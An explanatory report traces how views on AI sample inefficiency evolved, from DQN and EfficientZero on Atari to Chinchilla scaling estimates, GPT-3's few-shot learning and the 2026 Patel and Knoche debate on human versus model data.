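# How opinion on AI sample inefficiency changed, from deep reinforcement learning to large language models

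## What is sample efficiency, and how far are AI models behind people?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A sample is one unit of experience, such as a frame of a video game, a practice attempt, or a piece of text. If one chess player needs a thousand games to reach a certain level and another needs a million, the first is a thousand times more sample-efficient. AI systems have long been less sample-efficient than people, and researchers have changed their minds more than once about how much this matters.

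The AI models in this report are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a score of the network's errors. Developers normally stop changing the weights once they release a model. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the method used to train the game-playing agents of the 2010s, a network learns by trial and error, receiving rewards for good outcomes. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learns mostly from text, which is divided into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. The finished model can often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no change to the weights. Researchers call this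 few-shot or in-context learning.

Two related ideas, generalization and continual learning, often come up in the debate. Generalization means performing well on cases that differ from the training data. A learner that generalizes well needs fewer samples because it can apply what it learns from each one to more cases. Continual learning means learning and retaining new things during use without losing earlier knowledge. People do this all day, but a model with fixed weights can do it only within its prompt or through notes that it stores elsewhere.

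### Three quantities under one name

People who say that AI needs too much data may mean any of three quantities. One is the data a network needs to learn a single task, starting from random weights. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, is an extreme case. In a 2026 LessWrong post, "Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap", Samuel Knoche estimates that AlphaStar learned from 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself.

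Another quantity is the data needed for general competence, which for a language model is the pre-training text. The last is the data a trained model needs to learn its next task. A few examples may be enough if they are given in the prompt, but further training of the weights takes much more data. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this training requires at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and hundreds to thousands of attempts by the model at each practice problem.

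Many striking comparisons mix these up. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but driving is a next task for someone who has already spent some 16 years seeing and moving. Comparing those 20 hours with the whole training history of a self-driving car leaves out the teenager's earlier learning. Patel anticipates this objection and says that even with the 16 years included, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data.

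### Counting the words

Patel's main comparison is about pre-training. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. His arithmetic is sound, since 18 years of 16-hour days is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold.

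That is the top of his range. At 10 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion. The published figures sit nearer the bottom. Knoche lists several models with public weights, among them Meta's Llama 3.1 at 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout at 40 trillion, which give ratios of 75,000 and 200,000. (Knoche's own text puts a 12-year-old's 100 million words "roughly four orders of magnitude" below a frontier corpus, that is, about ten thousand times. His corpus figures imply more than a hundred thousand.)

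Even the smaller ratio is enormous, but it compares only the amount of training data, not the skills learned from it. Sample efficiency is defined for a given level of skill, and a language model and an 18-year-old do not have the same skills. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knows more, across more subjects, than any person alive, and that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already seemed to beat people at predicting the next token. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore go toward a breadth of knowledge that no human has, and the ratio does not show how many.

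The gap looks smaller in a fairer test, where the model is limited to the kind and amount of data a child gets. Gwern cites several such narrow comparisons, including models trained on child-sized collections of text, and judges networks roughly as good as people in them. Press reports differ. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in August that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models. In November, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), in the Russian science magazine N + 1, described a network that learned from audio recordings covering a thousand days of infants' surroundings, and whose vocabulary grew at the same pace as real children's. Vocabulary is a narrow measure, however, and a toddler's vocabulary is a low standard for general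 competence.

### Evolution and the senses

A common objection to Patel's count is that it leaves out evolution, which on this view did humanity's pre-training, so the child's 200 million words only refine the result. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold that result. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. His figure is too high, and correcting it strengthens his argument, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes.

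This rules out inherited weights, but Patel accepts that people could inherit something smaller that is still valuable. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what learning aims at. Knoche objects that "evolution" alone doesn't answer the question, because someone still has to say what the genome encodes. His candidates include innate rewards such as curiosity, pain and social approval.

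There is some evidence that a small head start helps, even one that contains no language. Knoche describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a language model first on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The model learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that skipped the first stage. It also beat a model whose first stage used ten times as much web text. Still, a 1.6-fold speedup is far smaller than a factor of 50,000.

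Patel's second reply compares how efficiently people and models learn the next task, which seems to be the right measure. Even if evolution justifies the trillions of pre-training tokens, the model has by then more than caught up with a newborn. Yet Patel says models still need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, which an educated person does not.

Others object that words are a tiny share of what a child takes in. Patel accepts that counting all the senses would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, that would be only a hundredth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Knoche counts bits instead. He estimates that a retina sends about 10 bits per second through each of a million nerve fibres, adds a fifth for the second eye, and multiplies by the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12. By this count, the child has taken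 in 2.4 million billion bits, about 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each.

The reply is that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's learning methods imply for AI, made this point in answering Knoche. From memory, he put the visual share of the sensory data reaching the brain at more than 99%, so a person blind from birth misses nearly all of the data but is about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. Gwern is a little more guarded, writing that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. He also thinks the raw bit rate is meaningless because most of the input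 is so predictable that someone looking at a screen in a room receives very little new information.

This reply is strong against the bit count, because if a learner can lose 99% of the bits and still learn almost as well, bits are the wrong unit. Knoche also makes a more modest claim, that a child attaches words to things it already knows, while a text-only model has to work out meanings from other words. The reply is weaker against this claim, because a blind child still touches things, moves and is spoken to. But many frontier models now train on images as well, and Byrnes asks that any fair table count those too.

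### Would a larger network close the gap?

The remaining objection is that the brain is a bigger network. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that current frontier models have very roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger networks learn more from each sample, which Gwern calls one of the most universal observations in the study of scaling. So perhaps making a model larger would be enough to bring it to human efficiency.

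A formula from 2022 allows a rough test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the loss L that each one reached:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite data. The published exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The paper is usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the 70-billion-parameter model trained to check the result.

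Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. A model is compute-optimal when it reaches its loss with the least compute, so shifting a little compute between size and data would not lower the loss. This happens when a times the size penalty equals b times the data penalty. With the published exponents, the size penalty is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data penalty.

If the model were infinitely large, the size penalty would disappear, and the data penalty could grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss returned to its original level. The data penalty is inversely proportional to D^0.28, so the data could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. In general, the reduction factor is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). It doesn't depend on the constants A, B and E or the size of the original model, so it is the same for any compute-optimal starting point.

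The exponents need checking because the original fit was faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed values less accurate.

| Exponents | a | b | Data saved by an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|
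| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, new fit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

Patel's own figure is "a factor of ~10", which, if anything, favors the objection. With the printed exponents, a brain-sized model, 20 times larger rather than infinitely larger, would save a factor of about 4.5. Even the full factor of 8.5 would reduce the unexplained gap only from 50,000 to nearly 6,000.

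This result depends on the assumption that the model is compute-optimal, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and many models are not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The ratio is so high because developers deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheap to run. Such a model has a large size penalty, so replacing it with an infinitely large one would reduce the data needed by more, by a factor of roughly 55 with the printed constants and about 170 with the corrected ones. These factors are rough, since LLaMA-3's 15 trillion tokens are 30 times the number in the longest training run used to fit the formula. Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens happens to match the assumption, at exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

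The formula also adds the two penalties separately, so in the formula a model's size never affects how much it gains from each extra token. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the penalties interact. On one large collection of training runs, that version's error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was barely better in the farthest extrapolations. Estimates for an infinitely large model extrapolate even farther, so they could depend a good deal on the choice of formula.

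Hoffmann and colleagues fitted runs that saw less than one full pass over the data, so D counts both fresh text and training steps. A learner short of data would reread, and Knoche notes that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as four times as much new text. Even if that saving multiplied with the 8.5, the product would be 34. Byrnes thinks rereading is irrelevant when comparing machines with people, because a person going over a memory is usually not taking in anything new at the time.

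Finally, the calculation uses loss as its measure. People do poorly at next-token prediction, so no human is on this curve, and a small drop in loss might bring a large jump in some useful ability, including the ability to learn from a prompt. The calculation bounds how much size can reduce the loss of transformers (the standard language-model design) trained with 2022 methods. It supports Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", but doesn't show what that curve is. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to look for training methods with better exponents.

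### The case that the gap mostly dissolves

Knoche thinks the gap has no single cause and that most of it disappears once the comparisons are fair. People arrive at each task with rich knowledge (the next section describes an experiment that stopped game players from using some of it). Companies had abundant text and limited computing power, so they had little reason to make models learn from less data. He also argues that the brain probably practises inside its own model of the world, a technique that works in games but nobody has yet applied to language models at full scale.

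He points to the prompt as the way a model learns its next task. A frontier model given one example of a new notation, or the manual for unfamiliar software, will often use it correctly at once. Patel's example of hundreds of professors is about the other route, learning through changes to the weights. The same model can learn quickly from the prompt and slowly through its weights, and much of the argument between the two camps comes from looking at different routes.

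Knoche also cites evidence that ordinary pre-training wastes data. In a 2025 experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in a fixed collection, then added these documents to the training data. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique text would have brought. The method needed extra compute, which fits Knoche's wider thesis that most of the available gains in sample efficiency require more compute. He also treats brain size as part of the explanation and cites the Chinchilla formula in support, but by the calculation above, size explains only a minor share of the gap in language under that formula.

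Byrnes had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how much computing AI needs. He guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run, and even train, on something like one gaming graphics card once somebody finds the right algorithm. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and Byrnes uses the term for something no present system amounts to. He told Knoche that his guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only a little on sample efficiency. He granted that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together", but he rejects it because brains learn continually and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

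Their sharpest exchange was about driving. Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's whole dataset, but he argued that a gap remains even when the data is equal. No existing general learning algorithm, he said, would drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. If one could, someone would already have done it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla actually do.

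Knoche conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but attributed much of the difficulty to hardware. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has over a thousand times as many synapses. EfficientZero V2 is a game-playing system that plans using a learned model of its game. Knoche estimated a 60% or so chance that a greatly enlarged version could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Nobody has built that version, and two years is still several hundred times longer than 30 hours.

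## Why did deep reinforcement learning draw the complaint, and was it answered?

The complaint arose from research on Atari games. Between 2013 and 2015 the London laboratory DeepMind built the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the pixels and the score. It started without the rules or any information about which shapes mattered. DeepMind used the same program and settings for every game, but trained a separate network on each.

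The network took in the last few screen images and produced a number for each joystick action. That number, the Q-value, was its estimate of the points still to come if it took the action, with later points counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent usually chose the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, so as to explore. Training then moved each estimate Q(s, a) towards

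r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here, s is the current screen, a is the action, r is the points it earned, and s′ is the next screen. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The network corrected each guess using the points it had just received and its own guess about the points to come. At first those later guesses were useless, and the score was the only outside information. It took many updates for a reward to change the guesses for the earlier moves that had earned it. DQN also stored past frames and trained on random draws from them, a technique called experience replay, which used each frame about eight times.

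*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared how much practice DQN and a person needed to play Frostbite, a game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo before the cold sets in. DeepMind's professional human tester had practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much, and still scored less than 10% of the human's level on Frostbite. Later versions did far better but also needed hundreds of hours. Lake and colleagues added that a person who knows Frostbite can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would have to be retrained. They recognised that the human started with a lifetime's understanding of objects and causes, but thought the comparison still held because that understanding was what machines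 lacked.

### Irpan's case against deep RL

In February 2018 Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain, turned the complaint into a general warning about the field in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He began with Rainbow, a DeepMind agent that combined several improvements to DQN. Its median score across 57 Atari games passed the human level after about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up in minutes. Even this was an improvement, since the previous record-holder had needed 70 million frames (324 hours) and the original DQN had not reached the human median after 200 million.

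Deep RL was no more sample-efficient at controlling simulated robots. Standard tasks in a physics simulator took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though the program was given the position and speed of every joint and didn't have to work from images. Irpan admired DeepMind's simulated runners, which learned to clear obstacles, but noted that they had taken 6,400 hours of processor time. He judged deep RL "still orders of magnitude above a practical level of sample efficiency".

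One could answer that samples are free in a game. Irpan agreed, and said that this was the trouble, because most real settings are not like that. A robot has to make its mistakes in real time and with real parts. When he looked for deep RL in commercial use, the best he could find were two Google projects, one that cut power use in data centres and one that designed neural networks. The second was an exception to his own complaint. In the research behind it, deep RL had found a leading network design after only 12,800 trials, which he put down to an unusually informative reward. (Each trial, admittedly, meant training a whole network.)

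He also complained that agents generalized badly, which makes the sample problem worse. A network trained on one Atari game was no use on another, so the 83 hours produced only one skill. In another experiment, pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other, but an agent played badly against an opponent from a different training run, even though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

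Training was also unstable. Irpan trained an agent ten times with identical settings to balance a simulated pendulum, about the simplest task available, and three of the runs failed. A researcher therefore can't tell from one failure whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the run was unlucky. If a task takes a million steps, five repetitions take five million, and trying several settings multiplies that total again.

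Irpan was not predicting that the field would fail, and he listed several ways out:

- Faster hardware would make waste matter less, though he doubted that it would fix everything.
- An agent with a learned model of its world could practise in imagination. He thought this would save samples, but that models built from images were "usually too hard" to learn.
- Transfer from earlier tasks could speed up new ones.
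- Good priors, meaning built-in or previously learned expectations about what the world is like, could cut learning time heavily.
- Reinforcement learning could serve only as a fine-tuning step, after a network had learned the basics some other way. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, had started by imitating human games. (Developers later trained language models in much this order.)

He told readers to ask him again in a few years.

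### How much do people bring to a game?

In an experiment published the same year, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps human players. They built a simple platform game and versions of it with familiar cues removed. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added decoys, disguised the ladders and ledges, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways. Most of these changes slowed players considerably even when made alone. When the researchers hid the main visual cues together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing the route.

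Most of these changes hardly affected a curiosity-driven learning agent tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never known, for example, that ladders are for climbing. It did slow down when similar objects no longer looked alike.

So on this game, at least a factor of ten in the human advantage came from knowledge that players had before they started. That is a large correction to comparisons like the one on Frostbite, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Twenty minutes is still a small fraction of 83 hours, although the games differ and the ratio means little. The players also kept some of their prior knowledge. As Knoche points out in his account of the experiment, they could still see, steer and expect objects to persist. Nobody can test how slow a person without those abilities would be.

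### More efficient agents, and hungrier ones

By 2020, two years after Irpan's post, some researchers thought the field had met his objections. In a reply titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, Chen Tessler said that huge advances in algorithms had dealt with most of them, including sample efficiency. But he acknowledged that everyone sets a different threshold for "works". His own was stability, meaning that agents find good solutions consistently instead of on lucky runs. He credited part of that stability to "extreme rates of parallelism", which means running many copies of the simulator at once. This collects more samples, so it helps little where samples are scarce.

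Florian Dorner gave a more careful answer in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), a study of published learning curves. Dorner defined an algorithm's efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a fixed score. On Atari, the best efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. On simulated robot tasks, it had doubled every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm read the joint positions directly, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

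Over the same years, however, the most ambitious projects used more data. Their training grew from 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play, to 90 billion, or more than 47 years. Hardware made this easy. DQN took nine and a half days to process its 200 million frames, while MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind agent, processed 20 billion in 12 hours. Dorner found that record scores grew about twice as fast as the best scores achieved with training fixed at 200 million frames. He concluded that roughly half the progress on Atari had come from using more samples.

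These rates are rough because Dorner estimated them from other people's charts and could not retune old algorithms, whose developers had seldom tried to use less data. Some of the gain was also easy to get. Researchers made Rainbow more than ten times as efficient at low sample counts just by retuning it to train more often on stored frames, in one case with 32 times the computation per sample. The trends also can't continue for long, since if one of them held for another six and a half years, a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single sample.

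### Two hours of Atari

The clearest reply to the complaint came from an agent that took Irpan's second way out, the learned world model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero and tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each game, with four frames to a step. That makes 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. The human players in the comparison also had about two hours to get used to each game. The benchmark scores an agent as

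(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that random play gets 0% and the human gets 100%. EfficientZero averaged 194.3%, with a median of 109.0%. On the same games DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, after 500 times as much play.

EfficientZero is built on MuZero, which learns to predict what its actions will lead to and searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. MuZero's predictions were poor with little data because it learned them mainly from rewards, and each reward is a single number that is often zero. Ye and colleagues also trained the network to make its prediction of the next state match the state it computes from the next real screen. Each frame then provides hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of one. Without this change, the mean score fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. Two smaller changes also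 helped. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, which is easier than predicting the exact frame in which a player will miss the ball in Pong. It also uses its current model to recalculate the value of old experience, which was collected when it played worse.

EfficientZero's results varied much more between games than the averages suggest. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it reached more than 14 times the human level, and that game alone accounts for over a quarter of the mean. In six games it stayed below 10% of the human level. One of these was Frostbite, the game Lake and colleagues had chosen five years earlier. After two hours of play, EfficientZero scored 296 there against the human's 4,335, a human-normalized score of about 5%.

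The explainer *EfficientZero* notes that Atari 100k also excludes games like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning a first point. Agents would probably have done worst on these games, because an agent that learns from the score has almost nothing to learn from until it earns that point. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games with the help of rewards for novelty, but it needed billions of frames. The explainer still presents EfficientZero's result as striking, because the agent started from random weights, while the human players had spent years in the real world and could draw analogies from other games.

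### Does imagined play count?

In 2021, Steven Byrnes questioned what EfficientZero's "two hours" of experience means. He imagined someone who plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, just long enough to learn the rules, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. By the usual count, this person becomes a master after 15 minutes of experience. EfficientZero's two hours likewise exclude the time it spends training on replayed frames and imagined moves. Training it on one game took about seven hours on four graphics processors.

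Gwern replied that the comparison was too harsh, because EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play, so the game keeps correcting its model, while the chess player might never find out about a rare rule that didn't come up in his 15 minutes. Gwern also argued that machines should get credit for learning from imagined games even if people can't do the same, because "the goal is to win". Byrnes accepted this for anyone who cares about Atari scores as such. But he was using sample efficiency as a clue to how the algorithms compare with the brain, so he wanted the imagined games counted. Another reply was that people may also rehearse a great deal without noticing it, for instance in dreams. Byrnes doubted that they do so unconsciously.

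Other evidence supports his account of how the gains came about. Researchers had taken the early success of an Atari agent with a learned model as proof that training on imagined experience saves data. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) then showed that Rainbow, which only replays stored frames, could outscore that agent with less experience and less computation. Both methods get more training from each real frame, and Rainbow's saving came from extra passes over old data.

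The right count depends on the use. For Irpan's robot, only real samples matter, because an imagined fall can't damage it, and by that count EfficientZero does answer his complaint. The two hours are much less informative as a comparison with human learning, because a fair comparison would also include the agent's imagined play and the player's earlier life. The first would count against the agent and the second against the human, and nobody has a common unit for them.

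### The record since 2021

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, by searching over a sample of possible actions instead of all of them. It beat DreamerV3, a widely used agent that also learns a world model, on 50 of 66 tasks. Its median score on Atari 100k was 129%, higher than EfficientZero's.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Searches ahead before each move | Scores from |
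|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | no | Ye and colleagues |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% | no | Ye and colleagues |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% | yes | Ye and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% | no | *DyMoDreamer* |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | yes | Knoche |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% | no | *DyMoDreamer* |

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the record-holder, but its own comparison covered only agents that don't search ahead. Much of the later work has also been on such agents. *DyMoDreamer* (September 2025) reported a median of 71%, the best of the six agents in its comparison but well short of the human level. *NASDAQ*'s agent (June 2026) scored slightly higher than DreamerV3 on the game Alien but only about a quarter as high on BattleZone. *Understanding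 and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) reported that a descendant of DQN had the best median in its comparison.

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) addressed Irpan's other complaint, that every game needs its own network. A single model trained on all the games scored 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for an earlier method that the researchers reran. This shows a reduction in network size more than an ability to generalize, because the model was scored only on games it had trained on.

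Scores on the hardest games have improved slowly. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported results for four agents on the same 26 games. The best agent scored about 1,205 on Alien, against a human score of 7,128, and 292 on Amidar, against 1,720. After the score for random play is subtracted from both the agent's and the human's, the agent reached about 15% of human level on each game, roughly twice what EfficientZero managed in 2021.

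## Did GPT-3's few-shot learning convince researchers that the problem was solved?

Few researchers said the problem was solved, and GPT-3's developers listed poor sample efficiency among its weaknesses. But GPT-3 could learn some tasks from a few examples, which the Atari agents never did. That led some people to worry less about how much training data a network needs before that.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020), began with a complaint much like the one about deep RL. To get good results on a new task, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model, which meant training its weights further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A person can often learn a new task from a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples, and the OpenAI team wanted to know whether a large enough model could do the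 same.

### How a prompt can replace training

Suppose someone wants the model to remove stray symbols from words. They could type:

```
h.o?u/s!e = house
g!a,r.d/e;n = garden
w/i.n?t!e,r =
```

The model predicts the next token, as it did in pre-training, and the most likely continuation after those lines is "winter". Each prediction depends on the whole prompt, so the examples change the model's output without any further training. The model retains nothing from them after the session ends.

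Brown and colleagues tested this with no examples (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is the one they called GPT-3, and it got these shares of the answers right:

| Task | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
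| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Turn a reversed word around | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Analogies from the SAT college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

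Examples in the prompt helped most on unusual puzzles that probably weren't in the model's training data. They helped less with trivia, where a correct answer depended on whether the model had already learned the fact.

Larger models also gained more from examples. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem, while the next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of them. All eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the difference came from size. Memorization explains little of it, at least for three-digit sums, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

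GPT-3's results were mixed compared with those of fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to outperform a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model. It also beat fine-tuned models on TriviaQA when none of the models could look anything up. But it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

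### The limitations in the paper

In the paper, Brown and colleagues list "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" as a limitation that language models broadly share. They wrote that GPT-3 is closer to human efficiency when it picks up a task from a prompt, but its pre-training still takes far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They suggested that experience of the physical world or better algorithms might help.

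GPT-3 was trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens as a person takes in, which Patel estimates at 200 million. Developers later widened that gap, training Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3.

In the same section, Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot learning is learning at all. A prompt might teach the model a new task, or it might only help the model recognize a task it already knows. They thought the answer varied by task. For example, GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pre-training, but it probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones from the prompt. They added that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch.

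### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern gave the fullest argument for optimism in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought that training a network on enough varied data makes it "dramatically more sample-efficient" at learning new tasks.

Gwern argued that a network learns shallow tricks early in training because they reduce its errors fastest. It can memorize the answers to many sums, for example. But internet text contains far too many sums to memorize, so a part of the network that actually adds will eventually predict better than one that looks up answers. Gwern applied the same reasoning to tasks. The internet is full of small tasks that differ slightly from one another, and learning each separately is inefficient, so training should favor a general procedure for working out the task from the surrounding text. A network with such a procedure needs only a few examples of a new task, because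 it did most of the learning during training.

Gwern cited experiments on game-playing agents that offered some support. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. If that holds generally, narrow training is part of the reason that, as Irpan complained, a network trained on one Atari game is useless on another.

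The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that ever larger simple neural networks, trained on ever more varied data, will eventually reach AGI. Gwern had long doubted it because, even if it was true in principle, it might have required more text than exists. GPT-3 changed his mind, partly because he calculated that it had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73.

That calculation mixes units. The 3.3 is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the formula behind the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by roughly a quarter. (The two figures also come from different collections of text.) If anything, the correction strengthens his argument, because he asked what a further fall of about 30% might bring, and that would have been a bigger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

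### Was GPT-3 already as efficient as a person?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went further in a LessWrong question titled *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient*. He asked how many times a fact had to appear in GPT-3's training data before the model could recall it. GPT-3 could identify several people from his own circle whose names got about ten thousand hits on Google, and he guessed that its training data mentioned each of them only a hundred to a thousand times. One reply distinguished total from marginal efficiency, arguing that GPT-3 had used data very inefficiently to reach its present level but could now learn further text tasks from little data.

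In another discussion Kokotajlo argued that the usual comparison between GPT-3 and people was incomplete. GPT-3 had trained on 3×10^11 tokens, a thousand times more than the roughly 3×10^8 that a person reads in 20 years at ten hours a week. But that person has also heard perhaps 1.5×10^8 tokens of speech and watched 20 years of the world, which he put at 10^17 pixels, or 10^16 after allowing for compression in the eye. The brain is also about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, and larger networks need less data. With all this included, he wrote, it was "not even clear" that people were more sample-efficient, but he said he didn't trust the argument enough to rely on it.

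A commenter replied that Kokotajlo had counted everything a person takes in but only some of what a person can do. People also walk, handle objects and deal with one another. The commenter thought people were far more sample-efficient whether one compared text with text or all experience with all abilities. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on a human lifetime of varied data, so nobody knew how well it would do.

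That was true, but it only makes the comparison uncertain. The rebuttal seems right that GPT-3 had shown skill with text after training on a thousand times as much text as a person encounters. As explained in the first section, the senses and the size of the brain probably account for only part of the difference.

### Irpan brings his dates forward

In August 2020 Irpan, who had written the 2018 warning about deep RL, revised his forecasts for AGI in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020). He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He moved the year by which he gave it a 10% chance of arriving from 2045 to 2035, and the year for a 50% chance from 2050 to 2045. He left the year for a 90% chance at 2070. He wrote that the exact years came from "a gut feeling".

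He had revised the dates before people began experimenting with GPT-3, though GPT-3 prompted him to write about the change. One reason for the revision was that his 2015 forecast had not allowed for better tools. He was also impressed by the range of things GPT-3 could do. He now expected computing power to account for 65% of progress towards AGI and new algorithms for 35%, whereas in 2015 he had guessed half each.

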